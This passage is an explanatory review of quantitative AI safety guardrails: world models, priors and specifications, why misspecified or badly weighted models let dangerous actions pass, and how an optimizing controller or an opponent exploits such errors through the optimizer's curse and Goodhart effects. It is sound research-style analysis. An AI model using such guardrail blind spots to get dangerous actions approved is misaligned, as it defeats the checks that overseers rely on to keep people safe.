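# Safety specifications built on a wrong model: misspecified priors, how they are exploited, and imprecise and agnostic remedies

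## What are a world model, a prior and a safety specification?

A safety specification for an AI system is a precise statement of which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. A common form requires the probability that an action causes harm to stay below some threshold. Engineers can't observe that probability directly, so they compute it from a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. A procedure called a guardrail then checks each proposed action against the specification and rejects those whose computed risk is too high.

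If the model leaves out the way the world works, or treats it as very unlikely, an action can pass the safety check and still be dangerous. An AI system that searches through many actions for valuable ones will tend to find such actions. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it leaves out the true world. A model that includes the true world but gives it too little weight is better described as "badly weighted".

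### Probabilities over possible worlds

Suppose an AI controller for a city's water network proposes raising the pressure in a main. If the pipe is sound, the chance that this hurts somebody is 0.001. If corrosion has weakened the pipe where no sensor reaches, the chance is 0.2. These two possibilities are the safe world and the trapped world. Each is a hypothesis, a possible account of how actions lead to outcomes, and together they form the hypothesis class, the set of worlds the controller considers.

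The prior is the set of probabilities that the hypotheses have before any data come in. Say the engineers give the trapped world 0.01 and the safe world 0.99. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that then arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities after the data:

posterior of a hypothesis = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

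If the controller raises the pressure once and somebody is hurt, multiplying each world's prior by its probability of harm gives 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for the trapped world and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the safe one. Dividing by the total raises the trapped world's probability from 1% to about 67%. Ten harmless pressure rises would instead lower it from 1% to about 0.11%, because ten harmless outcomes in a row have a probability of 0.107 in the trapped world and 0.99 in the safe one.

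A Bayesian forecasts the next outcome by averaging over all hypotheses, not by picking the most likely one. The posterior predictive probability of an event is the average of the probabilities the hypotheses give it, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability. Before any data, the weights are the prior. Expected utility is the same kind of average applied to value. Suppose the pressure rise gains the city 1 unit and a harm loses it 50. If the predictive probability of harm is 0.003, acting has an expected utility of about 1 − 50 × 0.003 = 0.85, against 0 for doing nothing. Bayesian decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so the controller should act. In the trapped world, where the probability of harm is 0.2, the same action has an expected utility of 1 − 50 × 0.2 = −9.

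No learner can start by considering every conceivable world. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, traces this to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which rule out a learner that treats all environments as equally possible. So someone has to choose a smaller class of worlds. If that class includes the true world and the prior gives that world a probability above zero, the prior has a "grain of truth" and the learning problem is realizable.

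### An action that passes the check

Now add a specification that allows at most a 1% chance of harm per action. Before any data, the guardrail's calculation looks like this:

| World | Prior | Chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Trapped | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Predictive probability | | | 0.00299 |

The predictive probability is about 0.003, less than a third of the limit, so the guardrail allows the action. If the world is trapped, the true probability is 0.2, twenty times the limit. The guardrail would have refused only if the engineers had given the trapped world a weight above roughly 4.5%.

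The specification may be adequate if one water main in a hundred really is corroded and the engineers run this check on many separate mains. About 0.3% of the pressure rises will then hurt somebody, so the specification holds on average, which may be all it was meant to do. Problems arise when 0.01 is a guess not based on such a frequency, or when the same hidden fault runs through the whole network, so that the mains are in effect a single draw and the risk doesn't average out. They also arise when the controller chooses among thousands of actions and ends up favouring those whose danger the model underestimates.

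### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal to build AI safety on such calculations. It criticises current practice because testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot establish its absence. It proposes that AI systems carry a quantitative guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof that a simple program can check.

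The definition also includes three criteria. The safety specification should encode society's risk criteria, preferably after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or a result that holds only as computation grows without limit. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

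A specification in this sense differs from the reward function that an ordinary learning agent maximises. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that beyond some point further optimisation brings no improvement. The 1% ceiling meets this requirement, but expected utility may not, since there may always be some action with a slightly higher value.

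"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator. At level 2, a learning system generates candidate causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit everything, and at level 4 the model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 has no world model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. The pressure example would fall somewhere around level 3, since its model is a short list of causal explanations that an engineer can inspect.

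They also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. First, a model can include uncertainty about itself. Second, the frightening scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could hardly do if accurate models were impossible. Third, every safety strategy rests on some assumptions about the world, so a method is no worse off for writing them down. I find the third reply hard to dispute, but it only supports stating assumptions and doesn't show how often the stated ones will be false. The second is weaker than it looks, because an AI system could contain an accurate model that human auditors can't read.

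### Uncertainty without probabilities

Economists and decision theorists call uncertainty Knightian when there are no grounds for choosing one probability over another. For example, an engineer may have failure statistics for pipes but no comparable data on how a city's residents will respond to an AI controller that no city has used.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For example, they suggest that it list a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, because a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and interpretable would itself amount to a general AI. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours.

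They also want the strength of the guarantee to depend on how much the model is trusted. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification over *n* steps in the model, then we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that it will do so in reality. With ε at 0.001 and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only 37%. To keep it at 99% over a hundred steps, ε has to be about 0.0001. Someone has to obtain ε from outside the model, because it is the probability that the model itself is wrong.

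Dalrymple (2024) makes the same demand in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It sets out a plan for a "gatekeeper", a guardrail that uses frontier AI to help build the world model and to search for the proofs. His example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. He wanted one formal language for both sorts of uncertainty, and argued that probability alone would not be enough because some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, or even a natural baseline from which to define "equally likely". One structure he pointed to replaces the single distribution with a convex set of distributions.

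The programme has since changed course. By November 2025 it had stopped the part meant for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, his successor as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann moved the £18 million for specialised machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million and lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA has dropped a planned second call for projects in which software controls physical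 processes, but the projects from the first call continue.

Ammann still wants a framework that allows for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists moving from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic" models among the programme's goals. But the first applications are in software and hardware security, where engineers wrote or designed much of what they are modelling. They can prove a lot about a firewall without a prior over physical unknowns such as corroded pipes, so success there would be little evidence of how well the approach works when the world model is mostly guesswork.

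### Four ways to be wrong

A guardrail that computes its probability without error can still mislead in at least four ways. The distinction matters because a fix for one may not help with another.

A prior can include the right hypotheses but give them bad weights. Here it gives the trapped world a weight of 0.01, when a competent inspector would have given it 0.1. With the inspector's weight, the predictive probability is about 0.021 and the guardrail refuses. Because the prior still has its grain of truth, observations can in principle correct it, but the observation that corrects it fastest is an injury.

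The true world may be missing from the hypothesis class. For example, the pipe may be sound but a downstream valve wired backwards, when no hypothesis mentions valves. That world has a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, its probability stays zero whatever the data. Dalrymple and colleagues note an example from formal verification, where attackers have broken verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. Gelb thinks such omissions are normal for an agent in the open world, because the real world is computationally more complex than any hypothesis a learner can hold. An AI system is also part of the world it is trying to model, so a perfect model would have to contain the system itself.

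*A wrong account of how the data arise.* The likelihood depends on assumptions about how observations are produced. Suppose the operators' log omits injuries that come to light weeks later. A clean entry is then nearly as probable in the trapped world as in the safe one, so ten clean entries should leave the weight on the trapped world close to 1%. If the model assumes that each clean entry proves nobody was hurt, the weight falls to 0.11%. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from driving, where a million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million only if road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Independence is another assumption that can be wrong. Two redundant sensors that each fail once in a thousand times fail together once in a million only if no common cause makes both fail.

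Harm can be wrongly defined or recorded even when the model of the pipes is perfect. "Harm" is a vague word with contested edge cases, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a chatbot's advice turns out harmful can depend on many facts about the person's circumstances. So engineers substitute something they can measure. The substitute may follow real harm closely in ordinary use but diverge from it once a system optimises against the substitute, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In the water example, suppose that the specification limits *recorded* injuries and that one injury in twenty is recorded. The recorded rate in the trapped world is then 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01, exactly the permitted 1%. The action passes even if everybody knows that the pipe is corroded, so more caution about which world is the true one would not help.

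### Small worlds and large ones

Leonard Savage, who gave Bayesian decision theory its modern form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), restricted it to what he called small worlds. Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, recalls that Savage drew the distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, the decision maker can always work through the possible consequences of each choice before making it, whereas in a large world some consequences cannot be worked out in advance. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world, and modern Bayesians have ignored this restriction.

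A board game with fixed rules is a very small world. The pressure example is also small, but only because it stipulates that there are just two possible worlds. For a real city, the list of hypotheses contains only what the engineers thought of, and the backwards valve was not on it. Within the list, Savage's theory gives a reason to trust the predictive probability of 0.003 and act on it. It gives no such reason to trust a probability assigned to everything outside the list. The second of the four errors occurs outside the list, where Knightian uncertainty is also hardest to avoid.

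### What makes a remedy usable

A method for making safe decisions is usable if it meets four conditions. One is that it must produce a decision, because a guardrail has to either allow an action or block it. Some methods that don't settle on a single probability fail this condition because they can leave two options incomparable.

A guardrail must permit useful actions, because nobody would use one that prevents harm by refusing everything. Dalrymple said of his own programme that safety counts for little unless the safe system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. He hoped for wide cooperation, assuming that AI operating within such safety guarantees could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

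The posterior has to be computed, and exact Bayesian inference over a rich class of hypotheses is typically intractable. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to use approximations, including neural networks that learn to sample from the posterior. A strong guarantee has to bound the errors these approximations introduce.

Finally, the guarantee must hold in the real world, not just in the model. The guardrail with two hypotheses and one prior does well on the other requirements: it gives a clear answer, lets the controller work, and can be calculated by hand in a minute. But its guarantee of at most 1% harm per action holds only in the safe world. In the trapped world, the harm is twenty times that limit.

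## Does more data repair a wrong model?

Engineers who doubt a world model often plan to correct it with more data. This usually works if the prior includes the true world but weights it badly, at least for the actions the system takes. If the prior leaves out the true world, more data make the system more certain of some other hypothesis, which may be dangerous to rely on.

### When the truth is among the hypotheses

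David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the basic result in 1962. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) describes it as apparently the first general theorem on how the predictions of successful forecasters converge. The theorem concerns two forecasters who see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the first gives probability zero to every event that the second does, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 according to the first forecaster, their forecasts merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero.

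This becomes a statement about learning when the first "forecaster" is the true world. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true world a positive weight *w*. Such a prior meets the condition because the learner's probability for any event is at least *w* times the true probability, so it is zero only if the true probability is zero.

The same inequality limits how much error a badly weighted prior can cause. Suppose each forecast is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. On average, over the whole future, the learner's total score is at most ln(1/*w*) below a perfect forecaster's. For the trapped world in the water example, which has a weight of 0.01, this limit is 4.6 nats. Because the limit is finite, the learner can't keep making large errors forever.

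*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, as usually interpreted, is about a Bayesian's own beliefs. A conclusion about reality requires the further assumption that reality satisfies the absolute continuity condition.

A second restriction matters more for a guardrail. Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the predictions become accurate only for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent follows. The agent may still have false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy.

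Suppose the water controller leaves the pressure alone for ten years, and that the safe and trapped worlds assign identical probabilities to everything that happens at normal pressure. Each observation then multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same likelihood, so the trapped world stays at 1%. Even if the controller forecasts normal operation perfectly, its predictive probability of harm from a pressure rise is still 0.003, while the true probability is 0.2 if the pipe is corroded. Guardrails constantly face this problem because they have to judge actions before anyone takes them.

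### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

To see what happens without a grain of truth, it helps to have a measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. The KL divergence of a hypothesis *Q* from the true distribution *P* is

KL(*P*, *Q*) = the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*))

It is the average score per observation that a forecaster loses by using *Q* instead of *P*. It equals zero only if the two distributions are the same.

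Bayes' rule compares hypotheses on this scale whether or not one of them is true. Each observation changes the log odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B by the logarithm of the ratio of A's likelihood to B's. If the observations are independent draws from one true distribution *P*, these changes average out to KL(*P*, B) − KL(*P*, A), so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially with the number of observations.

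Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, obtained a similar result for much richer classes of hypotheses and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior converges.

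Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and then the posterior need not converge. Suppose a coin is fair but the learner's only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds perform a random walk. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is common, and it puts the odds for one hypothesis above 10¹⁷ to 1. The walk is certain to return to even odds repeatedly, so the learner will at different times be almost certain of each false hypothesis.

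Bad weights are a milder problem. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) says that in models with a finite number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't remove the effect of a wrong likelihood. Even if the posterior centres on a tolerable hypothesis, its width may be wrong. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior. With a correct model and enough data, it also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, but this agreement no longer holds when the model is misspecified.

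Suppose a faulty logger records every sensor reading four times and the model treats the copies as independent. The estimate is still centred correctly, but its interval is half as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only about 67% of the time.

### Two coins that are not what they seem

Gelb has two examples of a learner that assumes the wrong kind of coin. The learner believes that the flips are independent with some fixed, unknown bias, and it starts with all biases equally likely. Its forecast then follows Laplace's rule of succession:

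probability that the next flip is heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

If the coin really has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. (The uniform prior gives no single bias a positive probability, so this isn't a case of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but the forecast of the next flip comes right anyway.)

If the flips strictly alternate, with heads on odd rounds and tails on even ones, the forecast settles at 1/2, the best the hypothesis class can offer. Gelb considers this a reasonable approximation, and it is for many purposes, such as betting on the proportion of heads in the next thousand flips. But the learner assigns a probability of about 1/4 to two heads in a row, which never occur, and a probability of 1/2 to tails on even rounds, when tails is certain. If tails stood for a pump failure, the forecast would be good enough to set the maintenance budget but not to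 decide whether to run the pump on round 40.

In the other example, the outcomes come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The first 31 flips contain 21 heads and 10 tails, so the forecast for heads is 22/33, or two-thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability close to 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it keeps favouring that outcome for roughly the first third of the new run, which is 11 flips in the run of 32 and 341 in the run of 1,024.

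More data make this worse. After 1,023 flips, the posterior has 95% of its weight within about three percentage points of a two-thirds bias towards tails, and the next 1,024 flips are all heads. Berk's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes observations from a fixed distribution. The proportion of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so no single bias remains closest to the truth. A physical system that drifts for longer and longer periods, or a population that slowly adapts to a new technology, could cause the same problem.

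### Why the closest hypothesis can be the dangerous one

Even when the observations come from a fixed distribution, the closest available hypothesis in Berk's theorem may be a poor guide to safety. KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts all of the data, and most of the data may have nothing to do with safety.

Suppose that each time a machine runs, it causes harm with probability 0.01. It also displays a status light that comes on half the time, independently and with no consequences. Engineers have two theories, neither of them true:

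| | Probability of harm | Probability that the light is on | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.036 nats |
| Theory B | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.087 nats |

Theory A understates the danger a hundredfold, while theory B is exactly right about the danger and somewhat wrong about the light. Yet A is closer to the truth, because B's error about the light can count against it a little on every run, whereas A's error counts heavily against it only on the one run in a hundred that causes harm. From equal priors, the expected log ratio after 200 runs is 200 × 0.051 = 10.2 nats, or odds of about 27,000 to 1 for theory A.

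Now suppose the specification allows a probability of harm of at most 0.001. Before any data, the posterior predictive probability is the average of 0.0001 and 0.01, about 0.005, and the guardrail refuses to run the machine. On the expected log ratio, it takes about 45 runs for the predictive probability to drop below the limit, after which the guardrail permits an action ten times as dangerous as the specification allows. In this example the engineers would have been safer if the guardrail had learned nothing. (A guardrail that consults the most cautious hypothesis still considered plausible would have the same problem once B no longer counted as plausible.)

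Individual histories differ a lot from the expected one. Each harm multiplies the odds for theory B by about 100, so a few early harms can keep B ahead. B still leads in roughly one history in eight after 200 runs, but very rarely after 2,000.

The rarer the harm, the less the data count against a theory that understates it. A theory that understates a harm of probability *p* by a factor of 100 loses an average of about 3.6 × *p* nats of log-likelihood per observation. For a one-in-a-million accident, that is a few millionths of a nat, and almost any small flaw in a rival theory's predictions of ordinary events will outweigh it.

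Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, argue that the harm done by a wrong model depends on the decision. In their example, a statistician fits a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to data from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. With a large sample, the estimate of the mean may still be accurate, but the estimated probability that the quantity falls in some interval can be far off. If the exponential distribution has a mean of 1, the closest normal distribution has the same mean but gives a probability of about 0.00003 for a value above 5. The true probability is 0.0067, about two hundred times higher. This mistake would invalidate a specification about extreme load but not one about average load.

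One response is to change what the learner tries to fit. Jewson describes how statisticians have replaced the logarithmic score in Bayes' rule with other measures of loss, so that the posterior concentrates on a different member of the class. If the engineers in the machine example score only the forecasts of harm and ignore the light, the expected log ratio after 200 runs favours theory B by about 1,400 to 1, and the guardrail would then work. But the engineers must know in advance which observations bear on safety, and they must observe some harm. In about 13% of histories nobody is hurt in 200 runs, and even this restricted score then favours A. Jewson adds that such a loss has no natural scale, so the width of the resulting posterior means nothing until somebody calibrates the loss.

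### Learning more slowly

A cheaper modification keeps the likelihood but weakens it. The generalised posterior is

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

where η is a positive number known as the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. For the faulty logger, η = 1/4 is an exact cure, since it makes four copies of a reading count as one.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed by simulation that standard Bayesian inference can fail badly even in ordinary linear regression. Their learner predicted a quantity from a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise, and it chose among models with up to 50 or 100 inputs. Only four inputs mattered, and the correct weights were among those the learner considered. Its only false assumption was that the noise is the same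 size at every data point. A coin toss decided whether each point was an ordinary noisy one or an "easy" one, with all inputs and the output exactly zero.

With the easy points in the data, the posterior moved towards models with many irrelevant inputs, even though those points lie exactly on the line the learner is trying to find. These models predicted poorly, and the learner was overconfident about how well it predicted. When the noise really was uniform, the same method performed excellently.

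This happens because a Bayesian forecast averages over hypotheses, and the average can behave unlike any of them. At the easy points the inputs are zero, so models with different weights make nearly the same prediction. The averaged forecast is narrow there and wide at the noisy points, where the models' predictions differ. This fits the data better than any single model in the class can, and Bayes' rule gives higher posterior probability to the complicated models that make it possible. The averaged forecast has a very good logarithmic score, but the squared error of its predictions and the learner's estimate of that error both get worse.

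Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, picks η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and records the expected loss from predicting each one with a single hypothesis drawn from the current posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage that bad hypotheses gain from being averaged together. In one experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right.

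It is less clear how much this should worry anyone. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own set-up "evilly chosen" and say that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study. With finitely many inputs, standard Bayes did eventually recover, though it needed many more observations with 100 possible inputs than with 50. They take this to suggest that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but they have not proved it. The experiments do establish that Berk's limit may be too far away to be useful, even if the closest hypothesis is a good one.

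A lower learning rate η offers limited protection for a guardrail, which needs predictive probabilities. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated, forecasts are nearly the same for every η in a fixed positive range. The learner ends up with the forecast of the closest hypothesis, including any miscalibration. In the machine example, halving η delays the guardrail's approval of the dangerous action from about 45 runs to about 90. The paper also finds that the choice of η can matter in small samples, and its theorem doesn't cover cases where the posterior never concentrates, which include Bayesian neural networks.

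There is also no agreed way to set η. Existing methods serve different goals, such as intervals with the right coverage or good predictions (*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, 2025). One recent proposal chooses η by simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this check can't distinguish between values of η in the standard linear model with normal noise.

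### Specifications learned from people

Sometimes the wrong model is a model of people. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour. Engineers might use them to learn a specification too subtle to write down. These methods rely on an assumption about how what people want leads to what they do, and if that assumption is false, more demonstrations won't necessarily correct the result.

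Three assumptions about how people choose actions are common. Under optimality, people always choose a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, people can make mistakes, but better actions are more likely. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its long-run value), where β sets how reliably people choose better actions. Under maximal causal entropy, people trade off getting more reward against behaving more randomly.

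*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors each assumption tolerates when the learner has seen unlimited data. If the learned reward function only has to recommend the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann assumption tolerates any behavior in which people take every action with some positive probability and the best actions with the highest. In the same case, the optimality assumption tolerates no error.

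A stricter requirement is that the learned reward function rank all policies correctly. This matters when a system can't reach the best policy and must choose among others. Under this requirement, Boltzmann rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β, and causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less people value later rewards) or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

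The 2023 results required an exact match. Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had supposed. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the real one, no bound lower than 0.5 can be placed on the error, a distance they describe as very large. The same holds for the assumed effects of actions.

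Some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour. Suppose we assign every situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*next situation*) − Φ(*current situation*) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, apart from a constant, so they don't affect which policies are better. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot distinguish the original reward function from the altered one, and may return either. If the person's real γ is 0.98, the additions no longer cancel, and each step earns an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(*next situation*). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can outweigh whatever the person wanted.

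Skalse and Abate also proved that a slight error in the observed behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily bad inference under any assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, that makes behaviour vary continuously with reward. A person who very slightly likes an outcome and a person who very slightly dislikes it will act almost alike, so a tiny error about their actions can reverse the preference the learner infers. An AI system that maximises the inferred reward will act on this slight preference as it would on a strong one, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best.

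These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and typical errors may be much smaller. But economists' estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so the assumed rate will nearly always be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence. It may also help to consider fewer reward functions. For example, a wrong discount rate does no damage if people only care about a single kind of event. But this restriction is safe only if the person's actual reward function is among those that remain.

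## How can a wrong model be exploited?

Suppose a guardrail judges 999 of 1,000 possible actions correctly but approves the last one, which is dangerous. A controller that picks actions at random will take the dangerous one 0.1% of the time. A controller that searches for the action with the highest payoff will take it every time if it has the highest payoff, even though the guardrail is just as accurate. Inspectors who test 100 of the 1,000 actions at random will miss the error 90% of the time.

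The damage from a wrong model depends on how often the model is wrong and on how the actions it evaluates are selected. Rare errors can become common in practice if a search favours actions that the model overrates, or if an opponent knows where the model is wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate was too high.

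Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages at least zero for the chosen one.

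The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because then only the errors separate them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 options and 4.9 for a million. If the water controller compares 1,000 pressure schedules all worth 1 unit, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, it will choose one that looks worth about 2.6.

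Real differences between the options reduce the effect. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 standard deviations. At a spacing of two, these figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original article put the overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).)

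Errors that all the estimates share also matter less here, because they don't change the ranking. Suppose two equally good options are each as likely to be overrated as underrated by some fixed amount. The top estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time, with an average error of zero, if the errors always agree. A shared error can still break a safety specification, as with a hidden fault that runs through the whole water network.

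Agents can make the same mistake while they are still learning. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can either stop with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many possible actions. Each of those actions gives a reward of −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better on average, but the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be positive, so a standard learning algorithm may move on anyway.

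### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior about how good such options usually are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best, uses a simple version:

corrected estimate = average + *h* × (estimate − average)

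Here *h* is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. If *h* is 0.5 and there are 1,000 options, the top estimate is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and only half of that gap is real. A decision maker who halves the gap will not be disappointed on average.

The correction works only if *h* is right. If the true value is 0.1, a decision maker who assumes 0.5 expects a gain of 1.6 standard deviations and gets only 0.3. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions the Bayesian remedy needs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the Bayesian calculation often takes too much computation to carry out. Supplying the distributions is a particular problem for a guardrail with a misspecified model, because the people who left out the backwards valve would have to estimate how wrong their model is likely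 to be.

The harm from further search depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measured value that is the sum of a true value and an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimising the measured value instead of the true one is only weakly bad. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, further optimisation can lower the true value. If the errors can also depend on the true value, the harm has no limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case, where the measured and true values become almost unrelated among the highest-scoring options, so further optimisation is useless rather than harmful.

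A guardrail that is usually accurate but occasionally mistakes a disaster for a safe action is closer to the harmful case than to the normal one. The action it misjudges most looks better than the alternatives almost entirely because of the guardrail's error.

### What gets past a safety check

Approval is a form of selection, even if the guardrail sees only one proposal, so even an unbiased test overestimates, on average, the effects of the changes that pass it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change whose true effect is −*e*, tested with a normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation *e*. The test gives a positive result about 16% of the time, and the system then accepts the change. In those cases, the measured effect exceeds the true effect by about 1.5*e* on average.

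Search makes this much worse when the most valuable actions are also the most dangerous. Higher water pressure, for example, may serve more households but put more strain on the pipes. Suppose the 100 most valuable of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the guardrail catches each of these with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A controller that proposes actions at random gets a dangerous one approved 0.1% of the time. But a controller that takes the most valuable approved action chooses a dangerous one whenever the guardrail misses at least one of the 100, which happens 63% of the time.

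A second guardrail that was equally accurate but made independent errors would reduce this to about 1%. If it makes the same errors as the first, it adds nothing. The extreme case is a controller that uses one model both to find an action and to check it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn of a similar problem in policy evaluation, using refugee matching as a case study. When analysts use a model estimated from data to judge a policy learned from data, the winner's curse makes the promised benefits too large.

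### A bet against a good predictor

Search finds errors in a model even when nobody intends harm. An opponent can also look for them on purpose, and may succeed even if each of the victim's beliefs seems reasonable. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb gives the example of a bet between Bob, a Bayesian, and Omega, a very good predictor.

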